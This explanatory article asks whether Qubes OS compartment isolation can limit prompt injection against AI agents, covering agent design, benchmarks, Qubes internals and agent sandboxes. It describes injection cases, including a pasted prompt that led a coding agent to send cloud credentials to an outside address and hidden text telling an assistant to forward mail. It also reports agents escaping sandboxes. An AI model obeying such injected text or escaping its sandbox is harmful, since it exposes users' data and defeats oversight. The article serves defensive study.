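# Can Qubes-style isolation contain prompt injection in AI agents?

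## Qubes, AI agents and prompt injection

Qubes OS is a security-focused operating system that divides one computer into isolated compartments called qubes. A user might do office work in one qube, online banking in another and casual browsing in a third, so that a hostile website that takes over the browsing qube gains no access to the bank account. Most qubes are virtual machines (software that behaves like a separate computer), and a program named Xen keeps them apart. Qubes OS's *Frequently asked questions (FAQ)* compares the system to having many computers on one desk and suggests that a typical user needs around five qubes. Qubes can also open each email attachment in its own disposable qube, whose changes are erased when it shuts down.

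The developers of Qubes OS assume that some attack will get through, so they work on limiting what it can reach. They put little trust in detection because antivirus programs look for known malware, and malware writers scramble their code until those programs no longer detect it.

AI agents raise the question of whether Qubes-style isolation can protect their users too. An agent that handles someone's email and shopping reads material from strangers all day, and it can send messages and spend money. Prompt injection, the attack that worries security researchers most, consists of text and needs no malware.

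### How an agent works

An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so its output causes actions. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) give a fuller working definition in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*: the system receives a high-level goal from a person, breaks it into sub-tasks, acts by calling tools or other agents, observes the results, revises its plan, and repeats until it reaches the goal or a stopping condition. They add that a human checks in much less often than the agent acts.

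The model only turns text into more text, so it cannot open a mailbox itself. A surrounding program gives it a list of tools, each with a name and arguments. A tool for sending email, for instance, takes a recipient, a subject and a body. When the model's output contains a request to use a tool, the program carries out the request and adds the result to the model's next input. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes the usual cycle as a thought, an action and an observation, repeated until the task is done.

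Many tools also need credentials, such as a password or an access token, to act on the user's behalf. The model may never see these credentials, because the surrounding program can hold them and use them when the model's output specifies an action. An agent's permissions are the data it can read and the actions its tools and credentials allow.

A model's context is all the text it receives when it produces its next output. For an agent, this includes the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the conversation so far, and whatever the tools have returned. The surrounding program joins these pieces into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes, and places special markers between them to show where the user's turn begins or where a tool's result starts. Hofer and colleagues point out that only these markers distinguish an instruction from a retrieved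 email. The model's architecture processes both in the same way. Developers train models to give more weight to text in trusted positions, but this training does not block instructions that appear elsewhere. Syed and colleagues describe the resulting weakness as basic to current models, which do not reliably tell trusted instructions from untrusted text.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

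Prompt injection exploits this weakness. It is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. (Jailbreaking is a neighbouring problem, in which the user is usually the attacker and wants the model to produce something its developer has prohibited.)

In a direct injection, the attacker's text arrives through the user's own input. *How we contain Claude across products*, by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes an internal exercise of this kind from February 2026. A researcher sent an employee a friendly email with a prompt to paste into Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt told the agent to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The model's defences had little sign of an attack to detect, since the instruction came from the legitimate user. The engineers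 concluded that only limits on the agent's environment would have stopped the attack, by blocking the outgoing request and keeping the credentials file out of reach.

An indirect injection arrives in content that the agent reads while doing something else, such as a web page or a shared document. The user did not write the instruction and, as *Where You Inject Matters* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) stresses, does not see it. This form matters more for everyday use because the attacker needs no contact with the user and only has to put text where an agent will find it.

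### An assistant with three errands

The owner of a small office might ask an AI assistant to answer a supplier's email about a late delivery, buy a printer, and research online what the law requires of offices that throw out old electronics. The assistant needs the mailbox for the email, a shop account and a payment card for the printer, and only a browser and somewhere to save notes for the research.

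During the morning, the assistant reads the supplier's message, several product pages with customer reviews, and a dozen articles about recycling. One of these contains a few lines of white text on a white background, instructing any AI assistant to forward the last month's correspondence to an address the owner doesn't know. The author might be a thief who has taken over the supplier's email account, or a stranger who posted a review. The damage depends on the answers to four questions.

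1. Does the hidden text steer the model? The assistant may ignore the lines, or it may treat them as part of its job.
2. What harm follows within the task? If the lines are in the supplier's email, the assistant already has the mailbox open, and forwarding messages is something its permissions allow.
3. Does the harm reach other compartments? If the lines are in an article about recycling, the damage depends on whether the assistant doing the research can also get at the mailbox or the payment card.
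4. Does the harm outlast the task? A steered assistant might save the instruction in its notes, and read it again next week when it orders paper.

An AI agent may be badly fooled by a prompt injection but do little damage because it has no access to anything worth stealing. A well-isolated agent may still send its owner's emails to an attacker through the email account it needs for its task. The Qubes developers designed the system to stop harm from spreading between compartments, and disposables address harm that persists. Neither feature changes how a model responds to text already in its context.

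### AgentDojo

Researchers measure how vulnerable agents are to prompt injection by attacking them in simulated environments. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced one of the standard test beds, AgentDojo, in 2024. It simulates an office workspace with email, calendar and cloud storage; a bank; a travel-booking service; and the team-chat program Slack. The tools in each setting read and change a stored state, so an email the agent sends appears in the simulated outbox.

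Each test pairs a harmless user task with an injection task, which is what the attacker wants done. AgentDojo has more than 900 such pairs. Its environments contain placeholders, called injection points, where an outsider's text would naturally appear, such as in the body of an email or in a file. In one pair that Hofer and colleagues reproduce, the user asks who else is coming to a networking event, and the calendar entry for the event contains an instruction to email a stranger. The agent has to read the entry to answer the question, so it encounters the attack while doing the user's task.

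After the run, a fixed program checks the state of the environment to see whether the email went out or the money moved, so scoring does not depend on anyone's reading of the agent's reply. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Researchers usually report it beside utility, the share of user tasks that the agent completes, because an agent that did nothing would have an attack success rate of zero. AgentDojo also includes a check that the agent can perform each injection task when a user asks for it openly, since a failed attack might otherwise reflect the agent's inability to do the task.

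An AgentDojo score depends heavily on how the attacks are written. Hofer and colleagues compared two automated methods against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 80 task pairs. One method searched for effective token strings using the model's internal gradients, and succeeded 24.1% of the time. The other had a second language model write plausible messages and revise them after each failure, and succeeded 45.2% of the time. Against OpenAI's much larger GPT-5, the second method succeeded about 5% of the time, and attacks tuned on the small models did not carry over to it. Guo and colleagues note that AgentDojo's tasks are fairly short and expose an agent to few kinds of material, which makes it a limited guide to an assistant that works for hours.

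### How often attacks succeed on current models

Model developers have made progress against prompt injection. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded roughly 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5–6% when the attacker had 100 attempts and could adapt between them. The figures come from the Agent Red Teaming benchmark of Gray Swan, a security firm that runs public competitions in attacking AI systems.

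A later model, Claude Fable 5.1, did well on a different Gray Swan benchmark, built from 1,804 attacks that had worked on several models in such competitions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, published in September, reports that attackers succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with fifteen. The lowest success rate against a rival developer's model was 9.2% after fifteen attempts, and most rivals fell between 24% and 53%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) has since announced the release of a successor, so the September figures are for the previous model.

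The same system card reports a much worse result. Gray Swan trained a stronger automated attacker on 40 programming scenarios and then gave it 200 attempts at each. It succeeded in 56.87% of attempts on Fable 5.1, and at least once in 38 of the 40 scenarios. Every successful attack worked on an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers in place of Fable 5.1 when a safety filter flags a request as a possible cybersecurity risk. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. Detectors that screen tool results for injected instructions cut the overall rate to 12.80%, though the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 scenarios. Anthropic considers this attacker far more advantaged than a real one, who could not practise on the target's exact situation. That is fair, but people using Fable 5.1 are still exposed to attacks on the older model.

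Results for a single model can also differ widely between settings. Claude Opus 5 let through no attacks in 129 browser scenarios, a result The Decoder covered in *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. But Opus 5 failed in 90.93% of attempts in programming tasks against the stronger attacker, without the detectors.

### What a small rate means over many attempts

Even a rate of 0.1% leaves a problem, because attackers can try again. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds. The chance that it fails is 1 − *p*, and if the attempts are independent, the chance that all *N* of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

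1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

With *p* = 0.001, this gives about 9.5% for 100 attempts and 63% for 1,000. The attacker passes even odds at attempt 693.

Real attempts are not independent, and the table shows how much this can matter by comparing the formula's results with published measurements. The figures for Opus 4.5, an older model, come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The models faced different tests, so only the last two columns are comparable.

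| Model | Success on one attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 0.1% | 100 | 9.5% | 5–6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.07% | 15 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

For Opus 4.5, the formula badly overstates the danger at 100 attempts, probably because *p* is an average over scenarios that differ in how often attacks succeed. If attacks succeeded 9.4% of the time in half of all scenarios and never in the other half, the average would be 4.7%, but no number of attempts would get the attacker past 50%. Guo and colleagues found such differences when they moved an injection around without changing its wording. An agent running on GPT-5.4 obeyed the instruction 2.6 times as often, on average, when it was in a project's documentation as when it was in a code or data file. The gap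 for Opus 4.7 may be partly due to rounding, since a true rate of 0.057% would round to 0.1% and yield 5.5% after 100 attempts.

Other departures from independence favour the attacker. An attacker who learns from each failure raises *p* over successive attempts. As Anthropic observes, an attacker can also send the same email to a thousand inboxes, and need not care whose assistant it works on. These attempts are not independent, because the recipients' assistants may well run on the same model. A message that fails on one will therefore tend to fail on most of them, but a message that works may work on a great many at once.

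The office owner cannot know which kind of message is in the inbox. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Anthropic's engineers hold that no defence inside the model will ever be completely effective, and they split the risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. Better training has made failures less likely, but the possible damage has grown as people give agents more access. Isolation can limit the damage without anyone having to predict what the model will do. For example, hidden text cannot make an agent give away a password that never enters the compartment where the agent runs.

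## How Qubes separates activities

Joanna Rutkowska, a Polish security researcher, spent years breaking into systems before she built Qubes. She had found holes in the Windows Vista kernel and in Xen, the program that Qubes now depends on. She founded Invisible Things Lab in 2007. Vervloesem (2010) reported in *Qubes* that her team later used what it had learned from attacks to design a safer operating system. Its first alpha version came out in April 2010.

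### Why the developers chose isolation

Rutkowska (2014), in *LinuxCon 2014 Qubes Keynote*, argued that no other protection works once an attacker controls the user's computer. Malware can read a message before the mail program encrypts it, or wait for the user to finish a two-factor login before emptying the account. Attackers often get in through ordinary programs such as web browsers and PDF readers.

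On Windows or a standard Linux system, all these programs share one kernel, the core of the operating system. An attacker who takes over the browser can usually read the user's other files immediately, and needs only one more flaw in the kernel or a driver to take control of the whole machine. The Qubes developers don't think that writing software without exploitable bugs, which they call "security by correctness", or hiding how the software works can provide reasonable security today.

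The Qubes developers tried to shrink the trusted computing base, the code that has to work correctly for everything else to be safe. They therefore chose Xen, a hypervisor, which is a program that creates and runs virtual machines. In *Qubes OS Architecture*, Rutkowska and Wojtczuk (2010) preferred Xen to KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, because a system based on Xen relies on much less trusted code.

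Separate computers would avoid the need for a hypervisor. *Software compartmentalization vs. physical separation* (Rutkowska, 2014) uses the examples of email and the anonymity software Tor to question the common belief that separate computers provide the best isolation. The Qubes developers concede that a flaw in Xen would not compromise a second laptop. But each laptop still runs an ordinary operating system, in which one bad attachment can expose everything on that laptop, and the owner has no generally secure way to move files between the two.

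### Xen, dom0 and templates

Programs such as VirtualBox run virtual machines on top of Windows or another operating system, so an attacker who controls that operating system also controls the virtual machines. Xen runs directly on the hardware, beneath every operating system on the computer. It gives each virtual machine its own share of memory and blocks access to the rest.

One virtual machine, called dom0, manages the others. It starts and stops qubes, draws the desktop and stores the rules for communication between qubes. An attacker who controls dom0 controls the computer, so Qubes keeps dom0 offline and users do their browsing and email in other qubes.

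Users do their work in app qubes, which get their software from a template. If the user installs a browser in the template, every app qube based on that template can run it. The app qubes can read the template's system files but not change them, and each has private storage for documents and settings. Malware in one app qube therefore cannot use the template to infect the others. But if the user installs a malicious package in the template, it reaches every qube based on that template.

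### Network, USB and windows

Network and USB drivers process data from outside the computer, which makes them attractive targets. Qubes runs them in service qubes instead of dom0. The sys-net qube runs the network card, and sys-usb runs the USB controllers. Another service qube, sys-firewall, sits between sys-net and the app qubes and applies each app qube's network rules.

The default configuration treats sys-net and sys-usb as untrusted. If a malicious USB stick takes over sys-usb, the attacker controls a qube that holds no documents. This isolation requires hardware support, because many devices can read and write memory without going through the processor. Intel's VT-d technology restricts each device to the memory of the qube that runs it. In the Tom's Hardware interview *Qubes OS*, Rutkowska said that using VT-d this way requires a radical redesign of the operating system, and that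 she was not surprised most vendors had chosen not to do it.

The desktop is another weak point, since every program needs to draw on it. *Skeletons hidden in Linux closet* (Invisible Things, 2010) described a way to escape a Linux sandbox through the display system that had probably worked for years. Linux programs traditionally communicate with the display through a large and complicated protocol, which leaves room for such flaws. Qubes uses a much simpler one, which adds only about 2,500 lines of code to dom0.

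Each qube draws the contents of its own windows, and dom0 adds a coloured border that the qube cannot change. A fake bank login page in the browsing qube may look perfect, but its border will have the wrong colour. In 2016 and 2024, the developers issued bulletins about bugs in these borders.

### Three errands in three qubes

The owner of the small office could divide the morning's errands like this:

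| Qube | Border | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| work | green | mailbox, supplier's files |
| shopping | yellow | shop account, payment card |
| untrusted | red | a browser with no accounts, research notes |

If one of the recycling articles exploits a flaw in the browser, the attacker gets the research notes and an internet connection. The mailbox and the payment card are in other virtual machines, with separate memory and storage.

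This separation only works if the owner keeps each activity in its assigned qube. Someone in a hurry may log in to the shop from the work qube because the order confirmation for the printer arrived there by email. Qubes cannot detect that the two activities should be separate, and malware in the work qube could then reach the shop account too.

### How one qube makes a request of another

People also need to move things between qubes, which they do through a mechanism called qrexec. An example policy in Qubes OS's *Qrexec* has three rules for requests from a qube called work-mail. The first covers requests to a qube called work-archive:

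`* * work-mail work-archive allow`

Suppose the user wants to copy an attachment from work-mail to work-archive. The request takes the following path.

1. Before any request, dom0 has opened a communication channel to each running qube. A small program called an agent, which has nothing to do with AI, listens at the qube's end.
2. A program in work-mail asks for the file-copying service, `qubes.Filecopy`, in work-archive. The request goes to dom0, because work-mail cannot start programs in another qube itself.
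3. dom0 identifies the sender by the channel, so a compromised qube cannot pass itself off as a different one.
4. dom0 looks through its policy for a line that matches the request. Here it finds the rule above, which allows the copy.
5. dom0 tells the agent in work-archive to start the program that handles `qubes.Filecopy` there.
6. The sending program's output becomes the receiving program's input, and the attachment arrives in a folder for incoming files.

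The sender chooses the data but not the program that receives it. If that program has a bug, a malicious file might still take over work-archive. The developers warn that a vulnerable service can be fatal to the system's security.

### Allow, ask and deny

Each line of a policy names a service, an optional argument, a source qube, a target qube and an action. An asterisk matches anything. The documentation gives this example for a service that connects devices:

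```
Device +device1 * * allow
Device +device2 * * deny
Device *        * * ask
```

Any qube can connect to the first device without the user's involvement, and dom0 refuses every request for the second. For all other devices, dom0 opens a dialog in which the user approves or rejects the request and picks the target qube. By default the dialog preselects no target, even if the source qube's request named one, and it never lists targets that the policy would deny.

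dom0 applies only the first line that matches a request. If the user moved the last line to the top, dom0 would ask about every device, including the second, and would never reach the denial. dom0 reads policy files in numerical order, so a user's rules in `30-user.policy` take precedence over the defaults in `90-default.policy`. If no line matches, dom0 denies the request.

A short rule can permit more than its author meant. The rule that lets work-mail call work-archive has an asterisk where the name of the service would go, so it covers file copying but also `qubes.VMShell`, a service that runs any command in the target. An attacker who took over work-mail could use it to take over work-archive as well. A safer rule would allow just the one service:

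`qubes.Filecopy * work-mail work-archive allow`

The developers also advise against using "ask" too often, since every extra decision is another chance for the user to make a mistake.

Experts get these rules wrong too. SecureDrop, a system through which sources send documents to journalists, runs its workstation on Qubes. When a journalist plugs in a USB stick, the workstation connects it to an offline qube called sd-devices. SecureDrop's *Advisory*, from November 2026, disclosed a policy mistake that let a compromised sd-devices connect to any other device, such as a webcam or a Bluetooth adapter. An attacker might have used Bluetooth to get documents out of a qube with no network connection. Exploiting the flaw required no bug in Xen, though the developers knew of no attacks that used it.

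### What Qubes promises

The project claims that "if one qube is compromised, the others remain safe." Even an attacker who can run any program in a qube with full administrator rights should be able to reach other qubes only through requests that the policy or the user allows.

Qubes does not protect anything inside a compromised qube. The developers apply this limit strictly. One of the Xen flaws listed in Qubes OS's *XSAs released on 2026-01-27* (2026) weakened the separation between programs within a single virtual machine. The developers ruled that it did not affect the security of Qubes, which does not rely on that separation. They also don't count attacks that only crash or freeze the computer as affecting its security.

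The isolation between qubes depends on a few components. *Qubes OS Security in the Public Record* (De Gregorio, 2026) lists Xen, the parts of dom0 that handle qrexec requests and windows, and the code that provides qubes with disks and network connections. Isolation also depends on the processor. A serious flaw in any of these can let an attacker escape from a qube.

The user decides which activities share a qube, where to open a link and when to approve a request. Copying a file from the untrusted qube to the work qube also copies any malware or hidden instructions to an AI assistant that the file contains.

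### Fifteen years of security bulletins

De Gregorio used public records to trace where flaws in Qubes have come from. The Xen Project publishes an advisory for each vulnerability it discloses, and the Qubes developers note whether each one affects Qubes. They marked 113 of the 464 advisories from March 2011 to January 2026, or 24%, as affecting it. The developers also publish their own security bulletins, which cover flaws in Xen and in everything else Qubes relies on. De Gregorio sorted all 109 bulletins from 2011 to August 2025 by matching keywords in their titles, then checked 30 against the full text and found one error.

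Of the 109 bulletins, 87 (79.8%) concerned hardware or software that Qubes takes from others, and 22 concerned code that the Qubes developers maintain. A growing share involved processors. Since 2018, 23 of 73 bulletins have dealt with processor microcode or with flaws in how processors run instructions before it is clear whether they are needed. These flaws can leak data from one virtual machine to another.

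These results fit the developers' aim of writing as little critical code as possible. They are much weaker evidence of how safe Qubes is, because an attacker who escapes through a bug in Xen gains as much access as one who escapes through a bug in qrexec. Xen also runs on many cloud servers, so it probably attracts more researchers than Qubes' own code does, and they will find more of its bugs.

The 24% figure needs similar care. Qubes OS's *XSAs released on 2026-07-28* (2026) gives reasons for dismissing nine advisories that the Xen Project published that day. Five concerned features that Qubes does not use or has turned off, so its lean configuration had a real benefit. Three could only cause a crash, which might still matter to a user, and the last let a qube learn information only about itself.

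One bulletin can cover several flaws. A bulletin from October 2017, for example, covered eight Xen advisories and a problem with the display code. De Gregorio also stresses that the record leaves out undiscovered flaws and does not measure how often attackers have broken into computers.

### The bulletins of 2026

De Gregorio found that the rate of new Qubes bulletins had been roughly flat since 2018. It has since risen sharply, from three in 2025 to sixteen in 2026 by late November. The most in any earlier year was thirteen, in 2022.

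Upstream components are still the main source of security flaws. Of the nine bulletins from March to August 2026, three concerned Xen, four concerned processors and one concerned the program that locks the screen. The ninth, *Qubes Security Bulletin 118* (2026), describes a flaw in the Qubes developers' own code for copying files out of dom0.

After a user copies a file from dom0 to a qube, the qube sends back a confirmation that includes the name of the last file it received. If the confirmation reported an error, dom0 put this name into a command that displayed a warning and ran the command through a shell, a program that interprets text as instructions. A filter replaced some dangerous characters in the name but missed others, including the single quotation mark. A compromised qube could therefore return a "file name" containing a command, which dom0 would run. The attacker would then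 control the whole computer, but only if the user copied a file from dom0 to the compromised qube.

The flaw resembles prompt injection, but programmers can reliably fix it by passing the text directly to the display program, whereas language models have no separate channel for data. The equivalent code in ordinary qubes already passed text directly and was safe.

The most serious bulletins concerned Xen. To let virtual machines exchange data, Xen keeps track of which pages of its memory each one allows others to use, and it checks these permissions before copying anything. In July, Qubes OS's *Qubes Security Bulletin 116* (2026) warned that Xen might check one page and then copy another. A second flaw in the same operation followed in November. Xen saved time on batches of copies by reusing earlier checks, sometimes when a new check was needed. According to The Hacker News' *Xen Hypervisor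 Flaws Let One Malicious VM Read and Write Any Other* (2026), a malicious virtual machine could read and change the memory of any other, including dom0. In every supported version of Qubes, an attacker in the untrusted qube could have reached the mailbox, the payment card and everything else.

Anthropic found the November flaw using its Claude model, and a second team later reported it independently. The Xen Project's advisory mentions no attacks. The flaw affects every version of Xen since 4.6, released in 2015, so it existed for most of the period De Gregorio studied but was not included in the count.

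The age of this flaw suggests that the rise in 2026 comes at least partly from better searching rather than worse code. Xen's advisory numbers also support this, rising by 56 between late January and late November, from 479 to 535, compared with an earlier average of about 31 a year. Intruder's *CVE-2026-119783* describes a flaw from the last batch that could leave a qube with access to memory that Xen had already taken back. Each repair makes Qubes safer in the long run, but attackers can also use AI to search for flaws, and they have no reason to publish what they find.

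Switching to another hypervisor would not remove the problem. In October 2026, *PwnEscape vulnerability lets you escape KVM* (Cimpanu, 2026) reported a flaw that let a virtual machine running on KVM break out into the host system. Qubes users can install updates promptly, but the developers normally test a security update with volunteers for about two weeks before releasing it to everyone, as they did for the November flaw. During those weeks, attackers could study the published fix while most users were still waiting for it.

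## Which parts of an agent a virtual machine encloses

When the office owner opens a recycling article in the untrusted qube, the browser's code, memory, downloads and saved passwords are all inside that qube. An AI agent doing the same research is usually spread over several places, so isolating one of them does not protect the others. The model runs on a provider's server, the loop that calls it may run on the owner's laptop, the code it writes may run in a virtual machine, and the mailbox may be on another company's server.

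### The model and its context

The strongest models run only on servers belonging to their developers or to cloud companies, so the model is almost always outside the virtual machine. According to Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*, the user's prompts and the files Claude reads go to the model provider with or without a sandbox. The virtual machine therefore needs at least one network connection, and the office owner cannot keep it offline as SecureDrop can keep a qube. In one case reported to Anthropic, hidden instructions caused an agent to steal files through its connection to Anthropic's own servers.

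The loop assembles the context and sends it to the model at every step. If a tool inside a virtual machine fetches a web page, the page's text, including any hidden instructions, leaves the virtual machine as the tool's result and joins the rest of the context. Putting the tool in a virtual machine therefore does not stop the text from steering the model.

### The loop and the code it runs

Developers often call the loop and its supporting software the "harness", and the place where the agent's code runs "compute". OpenAI and Anthropic both offer systems that keep the two apart. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* explains that when everything is in one container, the code runs right next to the user's credentials, and a container failure loses the whole run. OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* gives similar reasons for the split and advises developers to assume that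 attackers will attempt prompt injection.

Suppose a prompt injection leads an agent to write a script that searches the disk for passwords. If the script runs in a virtual machine, it can search only the files there. But the agent's loop carries out many actions without a script, such as reading a file or asking a mail service to send a message. If the loop runs outside the virtual machine, so do these actions. Moving the loop inside would restrict which local files it can read, but it could still send the message if the agent has permission to use the mailbox.

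### Connectors, credentials and files

Connectors link an agent to other software, such as a mailbox or a database. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for offering tools to a model. Local connectors run on the user's computer. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* warns that those bundled with plugins and desktop extensions have the same permissions as any other program the user runs. A virtual machine that encloses only the agent's code does not contain a flawed or malicious local connector.

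A remote connector runs on someone else's server. It cannot search the user's disk, but its operator can change how it works after the user has approved it. Users can inspect a local connector and keep it at a fixed version. Both kinds put their results into the agent's context, so even a mail connector without malicious code will deliver an attacker's email.

Credentials can stay outside the virtual machine. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* recommends that the agent send requests without a credential, such as a password or key, and that a proxy (a program that relays network traffic) add it before forwarding them. An attacker who controls the agent then cannot copy the credential and use it elsewhere. The attacker can still make the agent send requests, and the proxy will add the credential to any that its rules allow.

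Files are harder to keep out because the agent often needs them for its work. The user "mounts" a folder to make it available inside the compartment. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, can mount a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. Read-only access protects the original files from damage, but their contents can still be stolen, including the passwords often found in configuration files in programmers' project folders.

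The software also has to check where a path really leads. A folder can contain a symbolic link, which points to a file somewhere else. If the software approves the path before following the link, the agent may reach a file outside the folder.

### Anthropic's three arrangements

Anthropic has used three kinds of isolation boundary for its main agent products. It has since moved Cowork to the cloud, as the last column shows.

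| | claude.ai | Claude Code | Cowork on the desktop | Cowork in the cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | gVisor container | operating-system sandbox | virtual machine | temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers |
| Loop | Anthropic's servers | outside | first inside, later outside | inside |
| Agent's code | inside | inside | inside | inside |
| Local connectors | none | outside | first inside, later outside | outside, through the desktop app |
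| User's own files | no direct access | most readable, project folder writable | chosen folders | chosen folders, through the desktop app |

When Claude runs code in claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, it uses a temporary container on the company's servers. The code cannot touch the user's computer, so the engineers mainly had to protect Anthropic's systems and isolate customers from one another. Claude also cannot work directly on the user's files in this setup.

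Claude Code needs access to a programmer's files and tools. Its built-in sandbox uses operating system features, Seatbelt on a Mac and bubblewrap on Linux. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, commands by default can read most of the computer but can write only to the project folder and connect only to approved internet domains. If a command fails because of these limits, Claude can ask the user for permission to run it outside the sandbox.

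Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. The file reading and editing tools run in Claude Code's own process, where permission rules limit them, and connectors run unrestricted on the computer. Anthropic therefore considers the sandbox insufficient for unattended work. It recommends running all of Claude Code in a container or a virtual machine, or starting it through a separate program that applies the operating system's restrictions to every part.

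The engineers chose stronger isolation for Cowork because its users are less likely to know whether a command is dangerous. In the first version, the entire agent loop ran in a virtual machine with its own kernel and file system. It could access only two folders on the computer, the one the user had chosen and Claude's settings folder. The user's credentials stayed in the computer's password store. This was the closest of the three to an application in a qube.

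The virtual machine also hid Cowork's activity from the software that many companies use to monitor employees' computers for signs of an attack. Administrators could retrieve logs afterwards, but these are less useful for stopping an attack in progress.

### Why Cowork's loop left the virtual machine

Running everything in the virtual machine made Cowork unreliable, because Claude could not respond to the user if the virtual machine failed to start. The engineers therefore moved the agent loop onto the computer itself and left code execution inside the virtual machine. Claude could then help the user fix a failed start.

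They moved local connectors out of the virtual machine for other reasons. Connectors were harder to audit inside it, and virtual machine updates could break the software that connectors depended on. Some connectors could not run inside at all because they had to communicate with databases or other programs on the host computer.

Anthropic describes the security effect of moving the loop as "minimal", because the virtual machine still restricts which files and network connections the agent's code can use. That is fair for the risk from code, but the move changed what enforces the limits on everything else. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, reading and writing files, fetching web pages and running local connectors all happened on the computer, under the application's permission system.

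In the first version, a steered agent could already misuse the chosen folder, since the folder was mounted in the virtual machine. After the change, Cowork's own software had to keep the file tools within that folder. Anthropic's engineers warn in the same account that the software a company builds itself is often its weakest layer. They had also stressed, as an advantage of the original design, that no outside process could grant the agent an exception. Local connectors lost more protection, since they moved out of a virtual machine and ran with the user's ordinary permissions.

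In the new design, Cowork refused to run shell commands if the virtual machine could not start. Claude Code, by default, showed a warning and ran them without a sandbox, although administrators could change that default.

Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* says that Cowork sessions now run in the cloud by default, with the loop and code execution together in a temporary sandbox. Connector credentials never enter this sandbox, and a proxy outside it controls its network traffic. Existing desktop users can still run sessions locally, but Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* says that people with the new combined version of chat and Cowork cannot.

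The cloud version keeps the agent's code off the user's computer, but any local file that Claude opens goes to Anthropic's servers for processing. When a task needs local files, connectors or the browser, the cloud session reaches them through the desktop app. The sandbox's network rules do not cover connectors or Claude's web-fetching tool, and there is no sandbox when Claude clicks and types on the user's screen.

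### Which kernel the code uses

How well code is isolated depends largely on the kernel. Programs constantly make system calls, which are requests for the kernel to open files, send data or start other programs. Malicious code can use any of these calls to try to exploit a flaw in the kernel.

| Technology | Kernel that handles system calls | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | the computer's own | very low |
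| Ordinary container | the computer's own | low |
| gVisor container | mostly a substitute that runs as an ordinary program | almost none for pure calculation, but some file operations are 10–200 times slower |
| MicroVM | its own small kernel | under 125 milliseconds to start and under 5 MiB of extra memory, for Firecracker |
| Full virtual machine | its own full kernel | high |

A process sandbox, like the one in Claude Code, uses the kernel to block certain requests from a program. A container gives programs their own view of the files, network and other running programs, but they still share a kernel with everything else on the computer. In both cases, a single kernel flaw may let a program escape.

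gVisor puts another program in between, which handles most system calls itself. An attacker has to break gVisor first and then has only limited access to the real kernel. This makes simple system calls about twice as slow. The greatest slowdowns occur when a program opens and closes many files.

An attacker who exploits the kernel inside a virtual machine is still confined to that machine. Escaping requires another flaw, either in the hypervisor or in the software that imitates disks and network cards. A microVM such as Firecracker, which Amazon uses for its cloud services, leaves out most of these imitated devices, so there is less code to attack. Qubes uses full virtual machines, and the Xen flaws of 2026 show that a separate kernel does not guarantee safety. Anthropic cautions that virtual machines are not automatically more secure than gVisor.

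In May 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that the hypervisors and gVisor had been dependable across their products, but that a network proxy they had written themselves had failed. However, AI models have sometimes escaped sandboxes, and Techzine has since covered researchers' claim that an agent escaped Cowork's local virtual machine on a Mac.

### SideKernel

*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) describes a microVM for programming agents on Macs that encloses the agent's loop as well as the code. When the user types one command in a project folder, a new microVM starts with that folder mounted, and Claude Code runs inside it. A proxy on the Mac adds the user's Claude credentials to outgoing requests, so they do not remain in the microVM after the first login. If the agent needs a file from another folder, it sends a request that the user must approve on the Mac, much as dom0 asks a Qubes user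 to approve a transfer.

Prasakis accepted several risks to make the system easy to use. The agent can change or delete anything in the mounted folder. If a program in the microVM starts a web server, SideKernel automatically makes it available on the Mac, even if the server is malicious. The user can either allow all internet traffic or block everything except the connection to Claude, so an agent that needs a single website gets access to the whole internet.

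SideKernel passed 19 of 23 tests, the same number as Docker Sandboxes, a company's free product, while three other microVM systems passed 12 each. The tests measured convenience rather than resistance to attack. For example, they checked whether users could paste an image into Claude or keep installed software after a restart. Prasakis, who developed SideKernel, also chose and ran the tests. SideKernel has had no formal security review.

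The paper does not measure how much SideKernel slows a computer or how much memory it uses. The nearest evidence is a survey Prasakis ran beforehand, in which 4 of 33 current and former users of various agent sandboxes complained of slowness. Setting up the environment and getting network connections to work drew eight complaints each.

Of the 68 people in the survey who used programming agents, 26 (38.2%) currently ran them in a sandbox. Another seven had stopped, and 35 had never used one, mostly because they had never considered it. A third of the 68 worked in security, so Prasakis expects adoption among programmers generally to be lower. But seven of the 35 who had never used a sandbox were satisfied with the one built into their agent, so some of them may have been using a sandbox without counting it.

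### Separate tools with a shared context

Even if every tool has its own virtual machine, the tools' results can still end up in the same context. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) explains this problem by comparing agents with conventional computers. In this comparison, the model is an untrusted user, the software that runs the agent is the kernel, tools are system calls, and the context is working memory.

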